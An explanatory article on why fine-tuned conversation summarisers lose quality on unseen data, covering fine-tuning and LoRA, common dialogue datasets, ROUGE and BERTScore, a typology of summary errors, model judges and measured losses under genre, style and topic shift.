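# Why fine-tuned summarisation models fail on new conversations, and how to test one before use

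## Fine-tuned summarisers, conversational data and what counts as unseen

A conversation summariser is a program that writes a short account of a conversation from its transcript. Support centres, clinics and committees can all use one. For example, a support agent who closes a case often has to leave a few lines for the next colleague who deals with that customer. In *TWEETSUMM*, Feigenblat, Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) set out to automate this task.

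Summarisation programs are now language models, neural networks trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. An organisation can use such a model as it comes, steering it with a written instruction called a prompt, or train it further on the organisation's own transcripts and their summaries. This further training is called fine-tuning, or domain adaptation when the aim is to fit the model to one field or kind of text. The base model is the same model before fine-tuning, used with a prompt alone.

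Fine-tuning usually improves summaries of conversations like those in the training set. Problems start when the conversations change, for example because of a new product, longer calls, or callers who speak differently. An ordinary test doesn't detect these problems because its examples come from the same collection as the training examples.

### How fine-tuning works

The training material consists of pairs, each a transcript with a reference summary, the summary that the model should learn to imitate. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *QMSum*, write the transcript *X* as a sequence of turns, each one an utterance together with its speaker, and the summary as a sequence of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces one token at a time: at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the transcript and the summary so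 far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really comes next in the reference becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},X)$$

Here θ is the model's weights. A reference token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so low-probability tokens contribute most. Training averages this sum over many pairs and adjusts the weights to reduce the average. *TODSum* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the equivalent goal of maximising the log-probability of the summary given the dialogue.

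The training loss measures only agreement with the reference summary. If the references never mention the callback number, the model learns to leave it out. The loss penalises a correct summary that uses different words, and it adds no extra penalty when a statement is false. During training, the model also continues from the reference's earlier tokens rather than its own, so it isn't trained to recover from its own early mistakes.

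Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for a model of 7 billion weights at about 66 gigabytes, just within what a high-end graphics processor then offered. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that memory use by leaving the original weights fixed. It adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a chosen weight matrix *W*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, and training changes only *B* and *A*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The training loss is the same as in full fine-tuning. An organisation can keep one copy of the base model and a small file of added matrices for each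 department.

### Why organisations fine-tune small models

Strong general models summarise conversations well from a prompt alone, but one reason to fine-tune a summariser anyway is privacy. Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Open Dialogue Summarization Models* that organisations in medicine, law and customer support often prefer models with public weights to proprietary services, out of concern for users' data. Manuvinakurike's group limited their study to models of up to about 11 billion weights, partly because these can run on a PC, where the conversation need not leave the machine.

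Cost and speed also affect the choice of model. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models, up to the generation of GPT-5, the same one-line prompt on 1,800 conversations. They conclude that small models that answer without a preliminary reasoning phase are the only workable choice when computing power is limited and answers must come quickly. However, GPT-5 captured 81.7% of the key facts across all conversations, while the small Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, captured 50.9%. On meetings, the figures were 80.7% and 34.7%. Organisations fine-tune small models hoping to close some of this gap on their own kind of conversation. None of the 28 models was fine-tuned for the study, so it shows the size of the gap but not how much of it fine-tuning could close.

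Fine-tuning can also give a model a house style. Feigenblat's team told its summary writers to produce exactly one sentence on what the customer conveyed and one on how the agent responded. A prompt can describe this pattern, but training on a few thousand examples teaches a model to follow it more reliably.

Yang and Zhu (2023) object, in *Summarization of Dialogues and Conversations At Scale*, that maintaining a separate fine-tuned model for every dataset is impractical. They want methods that work across datasets. Until an organisation has one, it is tempting to use a model tuned on one kind of conversation for similar kinds too.

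### How conversation differs from written prose

A news writer sorts the facts, usually putting the important ones first, but the facts in a conversation are unsorted. Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) observe in *SAMSum Corpus* that the answer to a question may come several utterances later, and that important information is scattered among speakers. Speakers also use the first person, so the model must work out who "I" and "you" are at each turn. When an agent says "I'll ring you tomorrow", the summary has to state that the agent will ring the customer.

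People change their minds, too. In one of Zhao's booking dialogues, the customer asks for a three-star hotel, learns that none is free and settles for four stars. Both ratings are in the transcript, but only the four-star rating belongs in the summary as the booking. People also repeat themselves for emphasis and leave out what the other person already knows. In *CADS*, a review of 133 papers, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) trace much of the difficulty to the models' earlier training, which was largely on edited text such as news, research papers and Wikipedia. They report that newer models handle plain repetition better but still struggle to understand what speakers imply, pick out what matters and stay factual.

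Conversations also differ in where the content of the summary appears. *MediaSum* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the words of the summary cluster near the beginning of television interviews, whereas radio interviews repeat many of them at the end. Feigenblat estimated that, in the Twitter support chats, 75% of the summary sentences about the customer drew mainly on the customer's first message. Only 12% of those about the agent drew mainly on the agent's first message, since agents tend to open with greetings, sympathy and questions.

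### The common datasets

Public research depends on a small number of datasets. The six below recur throughout the literature, and Zhou's 2026 benchmark still draws on all of them. Their origins affect how much a good score on them means. For instance, *DialogSum* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) took its dialogues from websites and exam materials for learners of English.

| Dataset | Conversations | Summaries | Size |
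|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (Gliwa and colleagues) | Messenger chats invented by linguists | Short third-person accounts by language experts | 16,369 chats |
| DialogSum (Chen and colleagues) | Everyday dialogues from English-learning material | Annotators' summaries, at most a fifth of the dialogue's length | 13,460 dialogues |
| TweetSumm (Feigenblat and colleagues) | Real customer support on Twitter | Crowd workers' two sentences, one for each side | 1,100 dialogues |
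| TODSum (Zhao and colleagues) | Role-played bookings of hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis | Machine-written from the role-player's task sheet, with human corrections to a sample | 9,906 dialogues |
| MediaSum (Zhu and colleagues) | Interviews on the US broadcasters NPR and CNN | The broadcasters' own descriptions and topic lines | 463,596 transcripts |
| QMSum (Zhong and colleagues) | Product, academic and parliamentary meetings | Students' summaries in answer to set questions | 232 meetings, 1,808 question–summary pairs |

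Much of this data is talk that somebody wrote or staged. One person made up both sides of every SAMSum chat. The bookings in TODSum come from volunteers or paid workers acting out a task. Of the 232 meetings in QMSum, 137 are product meetings from an older collection, AMI, which according to Zhu and colleagues used actors in an artificial setting. Only TweetSumm and MediaSum consist entirely of talk that would have taken place anyway, though the speakers in MediaSum's interviews were in a sense performing for a broadcast audience.

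Yang and Zhu say conversational data are scarce mainly because most conversations are private, so few organisations can release them. Gliwa's group had two linguists check 50 of its invented chats, and they agreed that 94% could have come from a messenger app. This is some reassurance about style, but the check does not cover the errors and confusion that writers don't think to invent. The real data have also been filtered. Feigenblat's team dropped exchanges with fewer than six or more than twenty messages and those with more than two participants, and Chen's team corrected typos and grammar. A company's own archive still contains the kinds of conversations and errors that these steps removed.

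### Three qualities and two scores

Zhou's group did not evaluate fluency, which is whether a summary is grammatical and readable, because they considered current models good at it. Of the qualities they did evaluate, completeness and faithfulness matter most here. A summary is complete if it contains what its reader needs from the conversation, and leaving out something the reader needs is an omission. A summary is faithful if the conversation supports everything in it, and an unsupported statement is a hallucination.

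Completeness and faithfulness can both be measured by breaking text into single facts. Completeness is then the share of the conversation's key facts that appear in the summary, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. Faithfulness scores are mostly above 93%, but Zhou and colleagues obtained some 1.1 million facts from 50,400 summaries, about 22 in each, so a score of 95% still means roughly one unsupported statement per summary. Completeness is harder to define because different people want different things from the same conversation, which is why Zhong's team had their annotators write questions about each meeting.

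Checking facts is laborious, and for two decades researchers have mostly relied on ROUGE, which Lin (2004) introduced. It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with its reference. Suppose the reference is "The agent will send Maria a new router on Monday" and a model writes "The agent will send Maria a new router on Friday." Nine of the ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.90. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and eight of the nine pairs match, which gives 0.89. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and is also 0.90.

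Now suppose that the model writes "Maria gets a replacement router, which support ships on Monday." This has the right day, but it shares only five words and one pair with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fall to 0.50 and ROUGE-2 to 0.11. (In general one divides the matches by the length of the reference for recall and by the length of the summary for precision, then combines the two into an average known as F1. With ten words on each side all three agree.)

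Papers often multiply these scores by 100. Even a good summary is unlikely to score 100. When three people each summarised the same DialogSum test dialogues, their summaries averaged 53.35 in ROUGE-1 against one another.

BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and the score pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. Precision is the average similarity for the words in the summary, and recall is the average for those in the reference. A summary therefore gets credit for "replacement" where the reference has "new", but also for "Friday" where the reference has "Monday". Automatic scores share this weakness and several others.

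### What counts as unseen

Feigenblat and colleagues divided their dialogues at random, using 80% for training, 10% for adjusting settings and 10% for the final test. The split keeps the test dialogues out of fine-tuning, but it does not ensure that they differ in kind from the training dialogues. All the dialogues come from the same platform and passed through the same filters, and the same ten approved crowd workers wrote the summaries to the same two-sentence pattern. Such test data are called in-distribution, meaning that they are new examples drawn from the same source and in the same way as the training examples.

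For release decisions, unseen data are data that differ from the training examples in source, speakers, topic, format or time. Such a difference is called domain shift, and some kinds do much more harm than others. If a broadband company has tuned a model on last year's telephone calls, a call from last year that was left out of the training set is in-distribution. A web chat is unseen, and so is a call about a product launched this spring. One dataset can be split for either kind of test. Zhong's team picked their test meetings at random, so product, academic and parliamentary meetings appear in both the training and test sets. Someone who trained on only the product and academic meetings could use the parliamentary ones as unseen data.

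Public datasets may also have been in the base model's original training text, before any fine-tuning. Manuvinakurike and colleagues tested on SAMSum and DialogSum and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for the models they used.

With unseen data in hand, there are two comparisons to make. One sets the fine-tuned model at home against the same model elsewhere. The generalisation gap is its score on in-distribution data minus its score on unseen data. Chen and colleagues supply a small example from 2021, with a Transformer network that had no prior training on general text and is very weak by present standards. These are its ROUGE-1 scores:

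| | Tested on SAMSum | Tested on DialogSum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SAMSum | 37.20 | 31.72 |
| Trained on DialogSum | 31.74 | 35.91 |

The model trained on SAMSum scores 5.48 points lower on DialogSum than on SAMSum. About 1.3 points of that gap arise because DialogSum is the harder test, where even the model trained on it reaches only 35.91. The other 4.2 or so come from training on a different dataset. BART, a stronger model, scored 53.12 on SAMSum and 47.28 on DialogSum when it was trained on the matching dataset each time. That drop of 5.84 points, without any domain shift, is larger than the first model's whole gap.

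The other comparison avoids this problem by testing the fine-tuned model and its own base model on the same unseen data, so that a hard test is equally hard for both. In 2023, Manuvinakurike and colleagues tuned several small models on transcripts of US city council meetings and tested them on the chats of SAMSum and the dialogues of DialogSum. Tuning did not damage performance on these datasets, although they had warned that tuning on one kind of conversation might do so on another. Flan-T5-XL, one of the larger models, went from 0.48 to 0.49 in ROUGE-1 on SAMSum and from 0.37 to 0.38 on DialogSum, while the scores of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model tuned with LoRA did not change on either. The gains are slight and the models are old, so these results show only that harm is not inevitable.

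The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a base model scores 65 on unseen data, and a tuned version scores 85 on data like its training data but 70 on the unseen data. The tuned model has a gap of 15 points, but it is still the better choice for the unseen data. If it had scored 60 there, the base model would have been better. A buyer can use the gap to estimate how far performance will fall below the advertised score, and the comparison with the base model to help choose between the two.

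However, the base model needs a good prompt for the comparison to be fair. Manuvinakurike and colleagues found that the instruction-following version of Falcon-7B, a small model, scored 8% higher on ROUGE-L with the prompt "Given the above dialogue write a summary" than with "Generate a summary for this dialogue". That difference is larger than most of the gains from fine-tuning in the same study. The prompt should also at least describe the format of the reference summaries. Otherwise the base model will lose points to a tuned model that has learned the house style, whatever the quality of its content.

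## What goes wrong in a summary of a conversation

Two summaries with the same ROUGE score can contain quite different mistakes, some far more serious than others. The support call below and its summary are fictional, and almost every sentence of the summary contains a mistake.

### A support call and a flawed summary

A customer rings a broadband company and says the connection has dropped out every evening since a new router arrived, and that restarting it made no difference. When the agent asks about the router's lights, the customer says the power light is green and the internet light is amber. The agent offers an engineer's visit on Thursday, but the customer can't do Thursday, so they agree on Monday. The agent adds that the company may refund this month's fee if the engineer finds a fault in the line. The customer then asks what it would cost to cancel the contract. The agent doesn't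 know, but promises to find out and ring back the next day after six.

A model might summarise the call like this:

> The customer can't do Thursday and loses the broadband connection every evening. The agent offered an engineer's visit on Thursday, then moved it to Monday. Restarting the router made no difference. The power light is amber and the internet light green. The company will refund this month's fee if the engineer finds a fault in the line. The customer will ring back tomorrow after six. The agent apologised for the trouble, and she seemed satisfied.

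*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten types of error in summaries of dialogue, and this summary has all of them. The top five rows of the table concern speakers and whole turns, and the rest concern details within a turn.

| Error | In the summary | In the call |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | The customer rules out Thursday, then the agent offers it | The agent offered Thursday first |
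| Missed turn | Nothing about cancelling | The customer asked what cancelling would cost |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | The customer will ring back | The agent promised to ring back |
| Assumption about a speaker's identity | "She" | Nothing about the customer's gender |
| Claim told as fact | Restarting made no difference | The customer said so, and nobody checked |
| Details wrongly linked | Power light amber, internet light green | The other way round |
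| Changed meaning | The company will refund the fee | The company may refund the fee |
| Invented speech | The agent apologised | No apology |
| Invented comment | The customer seemed satisfied | No sign of satisfaction |
| Missed detail | Trouble every evening | Trouble every evening since the new router arrived |

The first two sentences of the summary are each true, but their order makes the agent look careless, as if it had offered Thursday to someone who had just ruled it out. Ramnath and colleagues saw many cases like this. In one, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, got three suggestions, and then explained that they had meant talk shows. The summary moved the wish for talk shows into the opening request, which made reasonable suggestions look like a mistake.

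Other errors in the summary would have practical consequences. If staff think the customer is supposed to ring back, nobody at the company will call. A colleague who accepts that the restart failed may not try it again. The company also won't learn that this customer is thinking of leaving.

Invented content can look just as ordinary. *FECT* (2025), a study of contact-centre transcripts, describes a real case in which a language model was asked why a customer had called. The transcript contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the customer had called about the management system. The suggested cause is that many models were not trained on voicemails, which would make this a small example of domain shift.

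Invented details are often reasonable guesses. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, compared GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, both given only a prompt, with older fine-tuned summarisers. In one chat, a man calls the other speaker "Honey", and the summary describes her as his daughter. Such guesses accounted for roughly 38% of the prompted models' errors but only 1% of errors by BART, a fine-tuned model. More than half of the fine-tuned models' errors were logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation. These models are old, but the difference suggests that a checklist written for one kind of summariser may miss the typical errors of another.

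### How often the errors occur

To measure how often each type of error occurs, Ramnath and colleagues took 200 conversations of at least four turns from a public collection of chats between people and an AI assistant. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with each conversation and asked it for a one-paragraph summary that covered all the key topics and added no thoughts about the conversation. Two annotators checked every summary for each type of error, marked the faulty sentences and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then settled disagreements and dropped eight poor examples, which left 192 dialogues and 835 summary sentences.

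At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. Seven of the ten types count as hallucinations here: wrong order, wrong speaker, assumed identity, wrong links, changed meaning, invented speech and invented comment. Hallucinations within a turn appeared in 62% of summaries and hallucinations about order or speaker in 24%, so about 16% had both. No summary assumed anything about a speaker's identity, probably because the transcripts called the speakers only "Human" and "Assistant".

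The researchers counted the other three types separately. A missed turn occurred in 29.7% of summaries and a claim presented as fact in 20.8%. Some detail was missing from 73.4%, but this measure counts the omission of any detail, and the researchers call it unrealistic.

The 70.3% is compatible with the high faithfulness scores that Zhou and colleagues reported, because most summaries can contain an error even when most of the facts in each are right. If each of the roughly 22 facts in a summary had an independent 95% chance of being right, 68% of summaries (1 − 0.95²²) would contain at least one error. In the annotated summaries, too, an error of a given type usually affected a single sentence.

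Llama made these errors without any fine-tuning for this study. An organisation that finds as many errors in a tuned model's summaries therefore can't blame the tuning until it has counted the base model's errors on the same conversations. Tuning can remove some of these errors and add others that the model learns from flawed training pairs. The 70.3% figure doesn't transfer directly to support calls or meetings, because it comes from one summariser and from written chats in which two speakers strictly alternate.

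Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that looks for questions about a meeting that an AI assistant will answer badly. On 20 meetings from QMSum, GPT-5.2-chat gave poor answers to 5.2% of the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to 15.3%. GPT-5.2-chat did worse on informal product meetings (7.0%) than on parliamentary sessions (3.4%), where speakers take more orderly turns. Across the three models tested, overconfident paraphrase made up 27.3% of the failures and words given to the wrong speaker 16.0%. GPT-5.2-chat's characteristic fault was inventing action items. These rates are for answers rather than summaries, a model judged the answers, and the system deliberately sought difficult questions, so the results show which errors persist but not how often a user would meet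 them.

### Where the errors fall

Claims stated as fact tended to come at the start of a summary, because people often open by explaining why they want something and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Invented speech and comments came mostly at the end, because the model tended to finish with a remark of its own. One summary ended by implying a misunderstanding about how to share playlists, when the assistant had only mentioned clicking "Play" and asked whether the person would like to try.

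Most of the other errors fell in the middle of the summary, and most missed turns came from the middle of the dialogue. But Ramnath and colleagues counted only the first sentence of a five-sentence summary as the start and only the last as the end, and they counted sixteen turns of a twenty-turn dialogue as the middle. Errors scattered at random would therefore also land mostly in the middle of a long dialogue. The clusters at the start and end of summaries are better evidence of a real pattern, and a reviewer with little time could usefully check the last sentence first.

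### Which errors model judges find

The study also tested four language models as judges. Each judge received the definition of one error type with examples, and decided whether each sentence of the summary contained that error. For missed turns, it checked each turn of the dialogue instead. If the judge flagged any sentence or turn, the whole summary counted as flagged. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries that the judge flagged and the share of sound summaries that it passed. Random guessing would score 50 on average.

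| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | 78 | 73 | 73 | 54 |
| Missed turn | 83 | 60 | 64 | 55 |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | 71 | 73 | 70 | 59 |
| Claim told as fact | 78 | 57 | 52 | 57 |
| Details wrongly linked | 69 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Changed meaning | 55 | 52 | 52 | 48 |
| Invented speech | 63 | 65 | 62 | 50 |
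| Invented comment | 73 | 73 | 64 | 64 |

All four judges were close to guessing on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes of wording that their annotators, who worked to a fairly strict standard, did not accept. If so, the low scores partly reflect disagreement about how large a change must be to count. It is harder to explain the gap on missed turns this way, where GPT-5 scored 83 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60, because a turn is usually either in the summary or not.

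In another test, the judges had to detect hallucination in general. GPT-5 scored 66 with a plain definition and 67 with the detailed list of types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 65 to 68 and Qwen from 60 to 63, while Llama fell from 64 to 61. A better list of errors helps a little, but it doesn't make a weak judge reliable by itself. The four judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

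### Why fluent summaries hide their errors

None of the ten types concerns grammar. Like Zhou's group, Ramnath and colleagues left fluency out, though they warn that models don't write every language as well as English. A reader can judge fluency from the summary alone, so the scoring guide in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) drops the source text when the judge marks it. To find a hallucination, the reader must compare the summary with the conversation, and to find an omission they must think of something the summary doesn't mention. Most people read a summary to avoid reading the transcript, so they can judge only its fluency, which is nearly always good.

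Bad grammar sometimes warned readers that an older model's summary was unreliable, but fluent summaries can contain errors too. Ferracane and colleagues found ungrammatical passages in BART's summaries and none in GPT-4's, yet about 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something that the dialogue didn't support. Fluency can also affect comparisons between summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) assessed informativeness and faithfulness separately from fluency and found that summaries written by people kept an advantage over those of language models.

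Ratings of overall quality have the same weakness. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial programs that write medical notes from recorded consultations. A doctor scored each note on ten attributes, including clarity and accuracy. The notes did best on consistency, usefulness and comprehensibility, but a note's total score was only weakly related to how serious its errors were.

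### Why completeness depends on the reader

Whether a summary is missing something depends on what its reader will use it for. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions to check whether a note covers the customer's issue, captures what the agent committed to, and is true to the conversation. A summary of the broadband call could omit the cancellation and still be complete by these questions, because the dropouts are the issue and the call back is the commitment. But a team whose job is to keep customers from leaving would consider that the most important omission.

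Readers in the same building can also judge notes differently. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists gave the same kind of AI-written notes similar overall ratings, but the psychologists rated them lower for succinctness, possibly because they want more of the patient's story and social circumstances kept. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence at most.

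Ramnath and colleagues check only whether each turn, other than greetings, appears in the summary in some form. They leave users to decide which omissions matter for their purpose, so the 29.7% they report includes some gaps that no reader would mind.

### Where error schemes disagree

For *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had linguists check 1,479 summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, each written by one of five models and focused on one topic. They sorted unfaithful sentences into seven types: outside information, a property or event attached to the wrong entity, opinion stated as fact, faulty reasoning, wrong tense or certainty, contradiction, and a subtle shift of meaning.

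Researchers disagree most sharply about summaries that state a speaker's claim as fact. Tang and colleagues count an opinion presented as fact as a factual error like any other. Ramnath and colleagues leave such claims out of their hallucination count because they consider them acceptable when little is at stake but a problem when, say, a client is talking to a bank. Including them would have put the share of summaries with a hallucination between 70.3% and 91.1%, depending on how many of the affected summaries already had another error.

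*TofuEval* also has no error type for turns in the wrong order. Its annotators judged one sentence at a time and did not mark errors that span sentences, so they would have found no error in the opening of the broadband summary. *TofuEval* scores completeness separately, using key points that one annotator writes down for each topic. Tang and colleagues adopted this method after finding that, without a written list, annotators changed their minds about what mattered depending on the summaries they had just read. The list makes scoring more consistent, but it reflects one person's idea of what a reader needs.

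Ramnath's group objects that "contradiction" overlaps with the other types. The swapped router lights, for instance, contradict the call and also attach a property to the wrong thing. Tang's team still agreed well on types, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower on whether a sentence contained an error at all, at 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for council meetings, and the researchers reviewed the labels themselves to remove false alarms.

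These choices affect the totals. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than Llama-3.3-70B, made a factual error in only 24.0% of its interview summaries and 14.7% of its council summaries. Its summaries had to stay under 50 words and cover a single topic, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes, and the annotators used different definitions of an error. An error rate from one scheme shouldn't be a benchmark for a model measured with another.

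### How severity depends on use

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all errors as equally severe, but in real use errors rarely are. As Ferracane and colleagues point out, it is usually harmless to guess that two people in a family chat are father and daughter. It is more dangerous to guess that a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar.

Draper's team had actors perform eight consultations and each of the seven programs write a note on every one. Four doctors then rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. One note recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. About 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of inaccuracies were severe, with an average rating of 4 or more, compared with only 5.3% of omissions. Even so, omissions accounted for 60% of the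 severe errors because there were so many of them.

The ranking of products can depend on how one adds up the errors. Draper and colleagues used two scores. The linear score adds the severity ratings *w*, and the exponential score adds *e*ʷ − *e*, so a negligible error (rated 2) contributes 4.67 and a fatal one (rated 5) contributes 146. A fatal error therefore counts as much as 31 negligible ones on the exponential score, but only two and a half on the linear score. Longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors or significantly fewer severe ones.

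A single wrong word can be a severe error. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which looked at summaries of patients' records rather than of conversations, describes a summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe" instead of "moderate". That error could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. *DIAL-SUMMER* would class it as a changed meaning, the type of error that all four model judges were worst at finding.

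## How much quality falls when the type of data changes

When the type of data changes, a fine-tuned summariser may lose almost none of its ROUGE score or more than half, depending largely on how the new data differs from the old. A summariser tuned on a company's broadband calls, for example, might be used on calls about television packages, calls taken by a contractor whose staff write notes differently, or the transcript of a board meeting. Most of the measurements come from news, research papers and online posts, and only a few from conversations.

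### Three levels of shift

*DomainSum* (Yuan and Zhang, 2024) sorts domain shifts into three levels. A genre shift changes the kind of document, for instance from news articles to chats. A style shift keeps the genre but changes the source, for instance from one newspaper to another, and with it the tone, length and way of summarising. A topic shift changes only the subject, for instance from a broadcaster's football reports to its crime reports. For the broadband company, the board meeting would be a genre shift, the contractor's calls a style shift and the television packages a topic shift.

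The scheme fits news better than conversation. A support call and a medical consultation are both spoken dialogues, but they differ in purpose, speakers and the kind of summary people want. Yuan and Zhang treat dialogue as a single genre and use only SAMSum to represent it, so their benchmark doesn't test how well a model trained on one kind of conversation summarises another.

### Measuring how datasets differ

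Yuan and Zhang describe each dataset by the relation between its documents and its summaries. Let |*D*| and |*S*| be the number of words in a document and its summary, and let *G*ᵢ be the sequences of *i* words in a text. Compression is the ratio of the two lengths, and coverage is the share of the summary's one-, two- and three-word sequences that also occur in the document:

$$\text{Compression}=\frac{|D|}{|S|}\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{|G_i(S)\cap G_i(D)|}{|G_i(S)|}$$

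Abstractiveness is the same average for the sequences that do not occur in the document, *N*ᵢ. Density uses *F*, the set of word runs that the summary copies, and squares the length of each run, so that long copied passages count for more:

$$\text{Abstractiveness}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{|N_i(S,D)|}{|G_i(S)|}\qquad \text{Density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2$$

Suppose an agent says "I will send you a new router on Monday", and the customer asks, "Thanks. Could it come before noon?" The agent answers, "It should, Maria, if the van is on time", and the customer ends with "Great, I will be at home." The conversation has 30 words and the summary "The agent will send Maria a new router on Monday" has ten, so compression is 30 / 10 = 3. Nine of the summary's ten words occur in the conversation, as do five of its nine pairs of adjacent words and three of its eight three-word sequences.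 Coverage is the average of these fractions (0.90, 0.56 and 0.38), which is 0.61, and abstractiveness is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The copied runs are "the", "will send", "Maria" and "a new router on Monday". Density is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the length of the summary, or (1 + 4 + 1 + 25) / 10 = 3.1. If the summary had copied the same nine words one at a time, density would be only 0.9.

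Under these formulas, coverage and abstractiveness always add up to 1. The published figures for CNN/DailyMail, a large news dataset, add up to 1.25, so at least one figure must have been calculated differently. They can still be used to compare datasets.

Documents in CNN/DailyMail are 14.5 times as long as their summaries, and coverage is 55%. In SAMSum, they are 5.8 times as long and coverage is 32%. This length ratio, called compression, varies eightfold across the five genres, threefold across five news publishers and by less than a third across five news topics. Coverage, however, varies slightly more among publishers than among genres.

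Yuan and Zhang also use a simpler measure, vocabulary overlap. They list the 10,000 most common words in each dataset, leaving out function words such as "the", and calculate how many words two lists share. Datasets from different publishers share more than 75% of these words, and datasets from different genres mostly share less than 60%. The overlap between topics varies. None of the measures had a statistically significant correlation with model scores across genres. Several did across publishers, but each of these correlations is based on only five datasets.

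### Two ways to score a loss

Systematic tests of summarisers across datasets are a few years older. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CDEvalSumm*, trained 11 systems on each of five datasets covering news, medical papers, patents and Reddit posts, and tested every version on all five. They proposed two summary figures. If *U*ᵢⱼ is the score of a model trained on dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*, and there are *N* datasets, then

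$$\text{Stiffness}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}U_{ij}\qquad \text{Stableness}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{U_{ij}}{U_{jj}}\times 100\%$$

Stiffness is the average score. Stableness compares each score with that of the same system trained on the test dataset itself, which accounts for some test sets being harder than others. In the paper's example, model A scores 48 and 45 when tested on the dataset it was trained on, and 40 and 41 when tested on a different one. Model B scores 61 and 69 on the same dataset, and 43 and 46 on a different one. A has the higher stableness (94 against 84), but B scores higher on every test. A model can lose little in relative terms simply because its scores were low to begin with.

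Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found larger losses in *Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*. They tuned BART on each of six datasets of papers, laws, reports, news and Reddit posts. Its average ROUGE-2 fell from 17.3 on the dataset it was tuned on to 7.5 on the others. BERTScore fell only from 89.7 to 86.6.

Three of the researchers also rated summaries of 60 documents from 1 to 5. The version tuned on news was the easiest to read, at 4.13, but scored only 2.27 for useful information, compared with 3.57 for versions tuned on matching data. A version tuned on a mixture of all six datasets scored 3.76, though the raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Tuning on a mixture helps only with the kinds of text it contains.

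### Losses by level in DomainSum

Yuan and Zhang compared the three levels by sampling up to 10,000 training examples and 500 test examples from each dataset. For genre, they trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on medical papers, Reddit posts, SAMSum chats and WikiHow instructions. For style, they trained on CNN's articles and tested on articles from four other US publishers. For topic, they trained on CNN's football reports and tested on its reports about crime, family, media and law.

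The table shows the average over the four tests at each level, calculated from the published scores. Each score is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100. "Home" is a model tuned on the same domain as the test, and "moved" is one tuned on the single source domain used at that level. The last three columns are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Shift | BART, home | BART, moved | Llama, base | Llama, home | Llama, moved |
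|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 25.98 | 17.45 | 18.94 | 18.72 | 15.78 |
| Style | 38.58 | 35.18 | 17.30 | 22.53 | 19.89 |
| Topic | 30.24 | 29.30 | 26.88 | 25.76 | 23.43 |

BART lost an average of 8.5 points (about 33%) when the genre changed, 3.4 points (about 9%) when the style changed and 0.9 points (about 3%) when the topic changed. The worst case was the SAMSum chats, where BART scored 37.61 after training on chats and 21.68 after training on news.

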